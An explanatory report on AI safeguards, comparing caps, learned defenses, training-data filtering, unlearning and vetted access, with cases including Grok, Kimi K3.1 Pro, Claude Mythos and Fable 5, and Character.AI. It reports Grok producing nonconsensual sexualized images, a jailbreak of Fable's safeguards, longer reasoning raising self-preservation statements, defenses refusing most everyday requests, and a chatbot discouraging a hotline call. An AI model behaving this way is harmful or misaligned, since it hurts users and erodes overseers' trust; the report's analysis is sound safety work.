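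The limits on Grok's sexualized images were only partly effective. Grok's public account on X stopped producing as many of them, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. But Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters still obtained such images from the chatbot, even after telling it that the subjects did not consent. According to the security company Malwarebytes, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in one round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a later one. That drop is small enough to be due to chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

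In this case, other companies' learned defenses did better than xAI's announced restriction. That restriction was probably at least partly a learned defense too, because software needs a trained model to recognize a real person or revealing clothing in a picture. A firm cap would have switched off all editing of uploaded photographs. People who wanted to brighten a holiday picture would have lost a convenience, but they had plenty of other software for that. Because the images included sexual abuse of children, xAI should have switched the feature off at the start of January and restored it once the safeguards worked.

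In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described a WIRED investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform. xAI removed the ones WIRED had found. The images may have been made before January, and a limit on new output does not remove images already in circulation.

In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had also opened an inquiry after reports of deepfakes (The News International, 2026, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*).

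An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, while the European Commission had still not reached a decision in its investigation of X under an older law, the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if regulators don't enforce the ones they have. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its services, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok.

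### Does limiting reasoning make a model safer?

A developer can also limit how many tokens a reasoning model uses for intermediate steps. A lower limit saves money and probably makes the model worse at hard tasks, including harmful ones. It also gives the model less opportunity to work out that a request is harmful.

Most of the evidence suggests that longer reasoning helps models resist attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer without training them against the attacks. The attack success rate fell toward zero in many cases, with important exceptions. Fu and colleagues found in their long-context tests that more reasoning helped at every prompt length, but the gains shrank as reasoning increased. They present this as a clue to why models fail, rather than as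 a defense.

Whether an attacker can see a model's reasoning seems to matter a great deal. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning made smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, more robust as long as the intermediate steps stayed hidden. When attackers had access to those steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Hiding the steps may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes extract them and can also attack through the tools a model uses while it reasons.

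Longer reasoning can also cause problems without an attacker. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that models became less accurate on some tasks as they reasoned for longer. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4's answers expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer, though answers to test questions are weak evidence of how the model would act.

The evidence is too thin to say whether a cap on reasoning makes models safer overall. These studies mostly compare different amounts of reasoning rather than test a cap as a safeguard, and several of the models are now old. The way a developer imposes the limit may also matter. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (Balaji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained to keep to a length that the user sets. Such a model can plan its reasoning to fit a short limit, whereas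 software that cuts the reasoning off might do so just before the model identifies a problem.

For now, developers have little reason to shorten a model's reasoning for safety. Developers who shorten it to save money should repeat the safety tests at the new length, and those who show users the full reasoning should test against attackers who can read it.

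## Should a dangerous skill be removed, or kept for vetted users?

Limits on input, tools and output do little when the danger comes from what a model has learned. For example, someone who wants to break into a company's network may need only a short question and answer. A developer can remove the skill from the model for everyone, or keep it and offer it only to vetted users, whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Removal works best for narrow factual knowledge, and it matters most for open-weight models. Vetted access is usually better for a dual-use skill that defenders need, if the developer keeps control of the model.

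Cybersecurity is a hard case because finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and models need the skill for ordinary work. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that a model that writes code must also be able to find flaws to check its own work. Removing the skill completely would make the model's code less secure.

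### Filtering the training data

The most thorough way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some models learned from the full data. For others, the researchers first removed biology text that might help someone make a weapon.

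Their filter had two stages. Ordinary software searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and passed about 92% of the documents without further review. A small classifier then identified which of the rest were harmless biology. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list had flagged, which removed 8% to 9% of the data.

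A classifier that filters training data can make mistakes. But it runs before the model is trained, so users can't try prompt after prompt until one gets past it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Such tests can mislead, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when blind guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

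The filtered models also showed substantial resistance when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 training steps (updates to the model's parameters) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier methods had withstood less than a tenth as much training.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider this a very high barrier, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to get, since even the harmless stand-in data and tests cost over $200,000 to create. That would probably deter an amateur, but it is a small sum for a government laboratory.

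Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A filtered model with a search tool could look up some of what it never learned. They point out that a person with the same tool could find the material without the model's help. That point is less reassuring if the model is very capable, because it might explain papers that a novice could not follow.

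### Unlearning after training

A developer may discover a dangerous skill only when the model is finished, and retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive. Unlearning costs much less, but a little further training can reverse it. This may be because later training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over an ability and leaves the ability itself in place, according to a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues that O'Brien and colleagues cite.

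The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods for suppressing knowledge after training. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Scores below an unfiltered model | Scores slightly lower still |
| Later training on harmless text | The knowledge stays missing | The protection quickly fails |
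| Later training on relevant biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Dangerous text in the prompt | The model can use it | The model largely fails to use it |
| Relevant training and text in the prompt together | Fails | Fails |

Companies routinely retrain open-weight models on their own documents. Because even harmless training can make the protection fail, a company could remove it by accident. Filtering and circuit breaking together gave the best results overall, but the combination still failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

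O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to retrain. This didn't help much, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest why filtering works better against weapons knowledge than against offensive text. Precise facts come from a small share of documents, but a model needs no special knowledge to insult someone. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained with it.

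### What Moonshot's filtering achieved

Hacking is a broad skill rather than a narrow set of facts or a tendency, and much of it is ordinary programming, which a developer wants its model to be able to do. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

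| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points. Without the removal, the new model would have gained about 57 points on its predecessor, so Moonshot gave up roughly a sixth of the improvement. The released model is still much better at hacking than K3, even though Moonshot tried to limit that skill.

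Moonshot was improving the model's programming at the same time, and on one coding test it came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Better programming probably made the model better at hacking too, whether or not it trained on texts about cyberattacks. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new model probably kept whatever K3 had learned about attacks.

Moonshot said it only wanted to keep the release from pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own count, K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's model, so the removal was worthwhile by that standard. But developers should judge a removal by how much of the skill remains, and K3.1 Pro kept 81% of its hacking skill, so it would be a mistake to describe it as a model without that skill.

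The result also limits what we can conclude from *Deep Ignorance*. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, roughly 400 times as many as the filtered biology models. Those models were also weaker than other open models of their size, and they answered factual questions, which takes much less skill than carrying out a task. We therefore can't assume that filtering would reduce a large model's practical skill in biology to chance.

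### Why removal matters most for open-weight models

Moonshot could not rely on a classifier or a list of approved users, because it planned to publish the model's weights, the files that hold its parameters. After publication, gaps in the model's knowledge are the only safeguard left, and nobody can recall the copies.

This makes the decision before publication unusually important. If testing shows that a dangerous skill is still strong after filtering, the developer can try a stricter filter or keep the weights private. After publication, it can't correct a mistake the way a company that runs its own model can. Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones by some months, so skills that companies restrict today will probably reach open models unless those models' developers remove them.

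Filtering is also useful for a closed model. If an attacker gets past the classifier, the model still lacks the knowledge the attacker wants. But a company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, close accounts and update its safeguards, so it has less reason to remove a skill that many honest people need.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided on its own to keep a dangerous skill in its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and restrict who could use it. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under an initiative called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organizations so they could look for flaws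 in their own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

Amazon's cloud service also offered the model to organizations on an approved list. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says that companies critical to the internet and people who maintain open-source software came first. Only approved groups had accounts that could reach the model, so the restriction firmly limited access as long as approved users kept their accounts safe.

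Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. On June 9, nine weeks after announcing the restriction, it released two versions of a newer model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public.

The public release replaced a capability restriction with learned defenses. Fable 5 still had the hacking skill, so refusal training and classifiers had to keep the public from using it.

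### The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States too, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone. The order therefore also cut off American security teams, because a developer can restrict access only as precisely as it can check users' identities.

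The evidence for the order was thin. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The concern turned out to rest on a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it.

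Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities when the company gave them the same tasks. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but Stamos, who does not work for the company, reached the same view.

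On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, around 100 of them according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 had far fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it returned first because the government could name the organizations that would use it.

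Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic also promised to report security risks and to work with the government on future releases. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

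### GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that, amid the same national security concerns, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 Sol to vetted partners. OpenAI already had a program for approving such customers. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced the first participants in April, including open-source security teams, vulnerability researchers and large companies. OpenAI believes that advanced cyber skills should reach many defenders, but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". It later published a general guide for developers building products on GPT-5.6, so access had evidently widened.

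On September 30, Google announced that Gemini 4 Argon could find, confirm and repair critical software flaws without human help. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported the main evidence, which came partly from Google's internal tests. Argon had also found a critical flaw in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide, one that earlier leading models had missed.

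Google first offered Argon to defenders through Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which gives priority to groups such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. These defenders and Google's own teams were to get a version without cyber safeguards. Before the general release, Google strengthened the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development, and adjusted them in response to early testers. Google also took part in the government's voluntary process for examining models before release.

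Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers on October 13 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), after 13 days of limited access. Security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a single flaw, so 13 days was very short if the purpose was to let defenders repair their systems. The limited period makes more sense as time to test the safeguards. The defenders' longer-lasting advantage is access to the version without those safeguards.

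### The case for vetted access

Vetted access lets defenders use a dangerous skill before attackers have it. If Anthropic had removed the skill from Mythos Preview, its partners could not have used the model to search for flaws, and many of those flaws would have remained until someone else found them. If it had released the model to everyone, attackers could have started searching on the same day as defenders. Willison, who often criticizes AI companies' security, judged the restriction necessary.

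Vetted access also spares experts from being refused by a cautious filter. A classifier given only the text of a request has little basis for distinguishing a hospital's security team from a criminal who asks the same question, and vetting adds information about who is asking.

Vetted users can still misuse the skill or lose control of their accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that each organization has a 1% chance per year of having an account taken over by an outsider. With ten organizations, the chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With 150 organizations, it is 78%. Vetting therefore protects less as access widens, and a developer has to monitor even approved users. Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

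### Did Fable 5 add any risk?

Stamos organized an open letter asking the government to reverse the June order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). He mainly argued that other public models, including Chinese ones, would have given the Amazon researchers everything they got from Fable. Those models would do the same work without any bypass, because their developers had not tried to block it.

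He thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws, and especially good at writing working exploits. Given enough time and money, it could search an enormous program and turn the flaws it found into complete attacks. But he saw no evidence that Amazon had got Fable to do that.

Anthropic has since proposed four criteria for judging a jailbreak, and they support his argument:

- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
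- How many different harmful tasks does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or learn it?

The Amazon finding scores very low on the first criterion and apparently low on the second. A jailbreak that gives attackers only what they already have is a poor reason to recall a model.

This argument covers the jailbreak that Amazon found, but not every jailbreak that someone might find later. Fable 5 has the skills of Mythos 5, and Anthropic thinks someone will probably discover a universal jailbreak eventually. That person would get much of what the company withheld from the public in April. The government therefore had good reason to ask how strong Fable's safeguards were, but it had no good evidence that they had failed in a way that mattered. It would have done better to ask Anthropic to fix the classifier while the model stayed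 available.

The shutdown also harmed defense. Stamos thought Fable had looked very promising for automating security work such as detecting attacks. He considered it lucky that the model had been out for less than a week, because companies had not yet had time to build important systems around it.

### Who gets left out

Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that restricting advanced AI creates "a massive imbalance at the worst possible time". He thinks defenders should assume that attackers already have the leading models or ones almost as powerful. Attackers can ignore the rules that defenders have to follow.

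His objection applies most strongly to a restriction that removes a tool from everyone, as the June order did. It is weaker against Glasswing, which gave defenders the tool first. But such a program still leaves out most defenders. The first partners Anthropic named were among the world's largest companies and already had skilled security staff. A small town's water company needs help more, but it may never hear of the program or have anyone who could complete the application.

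Vetted access also gives a few companies and officials the power to decide who can use the best tools to protect their systems. A company they turn down may have to compete with one they approved. When the government let Mythos 5 return in June, US organizations got access first and international partners had to wait. AWS gives priority to open-source maintainers and Google to healthcare providers, which reduces the problem somewhat. When maintainers repair widely used software, for example, everyone who installs the repair is protected.

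Published rules would help too. Stamos compared the June order with the grounding of an aircraft. When regulators ground a Boeing plane, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the plane flying again. Anthropic had no written standard to meet. The company supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants that power to follow a transparent process set out in law. Developers should also publish rules for their own vetting programs. An organization that fails the vetting should at least learn why and have a way to apply again.

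### Grading access by user

A developer can keep a dangerous skill in a model and give only some users access to it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes using a classifier to assign the model's output to a risk category, such as advanced virology, and showing it to the user only if their verified credentials meet that category's requirements. A virologist at a known institute could then get an answer about viruses that an anonymous user could not.

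This would reduce over-refusal without opening every dangerous subject to every verified user. But it is only partly a cap, because it relies on a trained model to recognize the category, and an attacker who fools that model needs no credential. Someone also has to decide which credentials count, and a skilled amateur or a researcher in a poor country may have none that a US company recognizes.

AI companies have started to grade access in a simpler way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities through one program, and life scientists can apply for advanced biology through another. The cyber program covers Mythos and the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so a security team can work without the safeguards designed for the public even if it doesn't use the most powerful model.

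The same page shows how quickly general models catch up with restricted ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted organizations. A few weeks later, its general model, Opus 5.5, scored 67.6% without its safeguards on one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Vetting users can protect a particular model for a while, but the skill soon spreads to models with millions of users, where safety again depends on classifiers.

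O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to combine removal with vetted access. A company could filter dual-use knowledge out of its model, store it in a separate database, and let the model consult the database only for trusted users. Their filtered models were good at using text in the prompt, which is a weakness in an open-weight model but would be an advantage here. A jailbreak could not extract knowledge the model had never learned, and ordinary software could control access to the database.

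This would be a much firmer barrier than a classifier. It would probably work for a collection of laboratory methods but work poorly for hacking, which takes years of programming practice that a database of facts can't supply. O'Brien and colleagues have only suggested the idea, so a developer would have to test whether the model can use the database well enough for expert work.

### When to remove a skill and when to vet its users

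Removal is the better choice when the dangerous knowledge is narrow, few honest users need it, and tests show that the model still works well without it. The case for removal is much stronger if the developer plans to publish the weights. Details about making pathogens more infectious come closest to meeting these conditions. The few scientists who need them could use a separate model or a controlled database.

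Vetted access is better when the skill is hard to separate from general ability and defenders would lose a lot without it. The developer must also keep the weights private, be able to check who its users are, and watch for misuse. The skill has to go well beyond what other available models can do, because otherwise attackers could just use those models. Claude Mythos Preview met these conditions in April 2026.

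Neither removing a skill nor limiting it to vetted users makes sense when weaker public models already provide the same help, as with the flaws in Amazon's report. A restriction then takes the tool from people who follow the rules and barely affects anyone else. Both options also fail for common skills such as ordinary debugging, because millions of people need them and nobody could vet everyone. For those skills, a developer has to rely on safeguards that screen each request and on catching people who abuse the skills.

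A developer should not publish a model's weights if, after filtering, the model still has a skill that could do severe and lasting damage and no comparable model is freely available. The developer can still offer the model through its own service, where it can vet users and monitor use.

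## What do restrictions cost users?

Restrictions prevent users from doing some tasks with the model at all, block harmless work along with harmful work, and lead some users to turn to workarounds or less safe products. Caps and learned defenses both cause these problems but distribute them very differently.

### Who bears each cost

If an email assistant can't send mail, every user loses that function, including the great majority whom no attacker would have targeted. If the developer instead keeps the function and adds a classifier, most users notice nothing, and the burden falls on the people whose messages the classifier misjudges.

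Suppose 10,000 people each want the assistant to send ten replies a day. Without the send function, they have to open and send every draft themselves. At 15 seconds per draft, that takes each person two and a half minutes a day, or about 417 hours in total. A classifier that wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless messages, the error rate of Anthropic's command classifier, would stop 400 replies a day. If each took five minutes to sort out, users would lose about 33 hours a day in total.

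The classifier burdens users much less overall, but its mistakes may not be spread evenly. If all 400 blocked replies came from the same 40 people, none of their mail would go out. A hospice nurse who writes about lethal doses every day could easily be one of them. Developers who look only at the average error rate would miss such a pattern.

Workarounds can also harm people who never chose them. An employee who finds the company's assistant too limited might forward customers' confidential emails to a private account and use an unrestricted product there, which puts those customers at risk too.

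A cap can also benefit users, as when a sealed sandbox lets a coding agent work with fewer requests for approval.

### Learned defenses have costs too

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured the side effects of 11 defenses against jailbreaks on six small open-weight models. They compared each protected model with the same model unprotected, using harmful requests, harmless requests, and tests of mathematics, law, health knowledge and following instructions. These are some of the results for a Mistral model with seven billion parameters:

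| Defense | Harmful requests accepted | Everyday requests refused | Mathematics score | Health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 2% | 55% | 42% |
| PPL, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 27.5% | 43.3% | 55% | 42% |
| LlamaGuard, a separate model that checks answers | 25.5% | 2% | 55% | 14% |
| Intention Analysis, in which the model first works out what the user wants | 14% | 2.8% | 1% | 24% |
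| Self-Defend, in which the model examines the request before answering | 1% | 67.7% | 1% | 10% |
| SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of the prompt | 27.5% | 3.5% | 44% | 41% |

Self-Defend stopped nearly all the harmful requests, but it also refused two-thirds of the everyday ones and left the model almost unable to do mathematics. On a Llama model, the same defense didn't affect the mathematics score but lowered the health score from 53% to 14%. A developer therefore can't rely on results from another model.

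Over-refusal was often worse for harmless requests that contained sensitive words. With Self-Defend, the Mistral model refused 80.8% of those requests, compared with 0.4% without a defense. This kind of error would affect the hospice nurse.

Delay and energy use also varied. SmoothLLM increased both by more than 400% on the Llama model, while PPL added very little. Providers pay for the extra computing, but users wait longer and may eventually pay higher prices.

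Zhang and colleagues recommend simple filters such as PPL for general assistants because they preserve accuracy and take little compute. That advice is hard to accept because PPL refused 43% to 45% of everyday requests on all six models, and preserving accuracy doesn't help users whose requests are refused.

The harmful requests in the study were plain questions rather than disguised attacks, so the results may understate how much PPL and SmoothLLM protect against the attacks they were designed for. Commercial defenses can be much less intrusive. For example, Anthropic's first weapons filters refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. The study didn't test any caps, so it doesn't show whether a cap would have harmed users less. But a developer who rejects a cap because it harms users should also measure the harm from the learned defense.

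### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The service returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Because Italian users lost access suddenly while people in neighboring countries kept it, economists could treat the suspension as a natural experiment.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in Italy with the change in Austria and France over the same days:

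effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

Subtracting the change in the other countries removes anything that affected all three, such as the approach of Easter. The method assumes that Italian programmers would otherwise have followed the same trend as those in the other countries.

The paper's main finding was that output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Output here meant the chance that a programmer published a new software release on a given day. That chance fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, and only among users who listed an employer or other organization. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

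Many Italians also looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points above the expected level on a 100-point scale. They averaged about 21 points above it over the working week. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the time spent finding workarounds probably explained the brief fall in output.

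Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced these results in a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days before the block and four after it. They found no overall fall in output, so the 50% figure is unreliable. However, programmers' chance of closing an "issue" (a reported problem or requested change) on a given day fell by about a third.

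In their first two business days without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record some output, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty answers had been slowing these programmers down. The researchers judged experience by the age of a GitHub account, which is a rough measure.

A longer study found clearer losses. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week suspension to four weeks after it. During the suspension, Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4%, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, they reviewed and discussed other people's work 9.6% more. Less experienced programmers lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky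 had found.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to capture work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. That seems right, and their result is the better guide to the effects of a cap that lasts for months. Programmers who lose a tool can spend a few days on work that doesn't need it, but they can't do so indefinitely.

Neither team knew which programmers had been using ChatGPT. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) raises this problem with Kreitmeir and Raschky's study, and it affects the longer study too. If a third of the programmers used ChatGPT, an average loss of 6.4% across all of them would mean an average loss of about 19% among users. Some users probably got around the block, which would further reduce the measured loss. Other AI tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, also remained available.

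### What people lose now

ChatGPT was only about four months old when Italy blocked it, so few people could have built their work around it. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had done so. The researchers asked ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students and workers in their twenties, to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary.

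Participants put off some tasks until the study ended and abandoned others. They accepted lower standards in their writing, and many had underestimated how long their work would take without AI. One of them, an English teacher, had to change her schedule or work overtime. A junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

They also reported benefits. Working through a problem themselves helped them understand it more clearly and feel more strongly that the result was their own. Some asked other people for help and found them more useful than a language model.

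The study had only ten participants, so it can't show how common these effects are. It may also understate the disruption, because participants volunteered and knew that access would return in four days. One student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, a choice people don't have under a permanent cap. But most caps remove one function rather than access to every language model, so they should disrupt work much less.

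### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters and was very popular with children. In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, reports that the boy had spent months in intimate conversations with its chatbots. Garcia's lawsuit described those conversations as grooming and sexual abuse and blamed the platform for his death. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, other families have sued, alleging that their children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform.

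The company first tried filters. On the day Garcia sued, it introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. But Dupré's publication, Futurism, soon found many chatbots devoted to suicide. In one test, a character discouraged a reporter from contacting a suicide hotline.

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Fortune (2025) reported that until then they could chat for two hours a day at first, and less later. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, cited unanswered questions about chatbots' long-term effects on teenagers. A better filter wouldn't have answered those questions, because a filter looks for forbidden content and a child can become dependent on a character through messages that are individually harmless.

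Character.AI planned to let teenagers make videos, stories and streams with the characters instead of chatting with them. It also introduced age checks that combined its own model with outside services such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Because the restriction depends partly on a model's estimate of age, a 15-year-old who passes as an adult can still chat, and an adult mistaken for a child loses access or has to prove their age.

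The restriction affected many young people. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a group of attorneys general counted 2.1 million US accounts whose holders had declared themselves under 18. Some of those accounts may be inactive, and the figure leaves out children who lied about their age.

There is little public evidence about what happened to these users. Some may have slept better or spent more time with friends, while others may have lost a source of comfort or moved to a less careful service. Without data on their well-being before and after the change, we can't tell whether the restriction helped them overall.

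Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 doesn't settle the question either. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes court papers that cite high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators. In 2025, the company spent about $10 million a month on computing while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, so it was losing money well before it restricted teenagers.

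OpenAI kept chat available to teenagers and added safeguards. In August 2026, it introduced a stricter mode for them and said it would try to enroll all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). In October, the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found it failed in five key areas, and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

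In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes blanket bans because they cut children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Her objection is stronger for a general assistant, which can explain algebra or help a child write in a second language, than for a service built around relationships with invented characters. On Character.AI, open-ended chat was both the main attraction and the source of the alleged harm. The company was right to remove it, and should have done so earlier, because the alleged harm was serious and the filters had worked badly.

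### Why users switch restrictions off

Many users can turn off a restriction that gets in their way. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. A user asks an agent to copy a settings file into a new project and later to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a secret key, so publishing the project leaks the key. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

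A sandbox without network access would have prevented the leak, but also kept the user from publishing anything. Adam and colleagues describe blanket restrictions of this kind as ones that users are "sure to disable quickly". This is their judgment rather than a measurement, but the rush for workarounds in Italy makes it plausible.

A narrower restriction can protect more people than a broad one if fewer users disable it. Suppose a broad cap prevents every leak while it is on, but 40% of users disable it. If users who disable a cap face the same risk as everyone else, the broad cap prevents 60% of leaks. A narrower cap that prevents 80% of leaks while it is on, and that 5% of users disable, prevents 76% overall. The difference would be greater if the people who disabled the broad cap were the ones who published most often.

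Adam and colleagues propose software that checks which effects a tool can have, such as writing files or contacting the network, and then limits each effect to suit the request. For example, an agent could write to the project's folder but not to the computer's system files. They have tried this only in preliminary experiments with one real tool server, and someone still has to write the rules.

Even if an administrator prevents employees from changing a setting, they can still use a different product on their own phones. Before locking a restriction in place, the administrator should find out which tasks it blocks and offer a safe way to do the most common ones.

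### Measuring the cost beforehand

Usage logs are the easiest place to start measuring how a restriction affects users. For a few weeks, a developer can record which requests a proposed cap would have blocked, without blocking them. The logs then show how many people the cap would affect and whether it would affect the same people every day. Microsoft cited data of this kind when it limited Bing chats to five turns.

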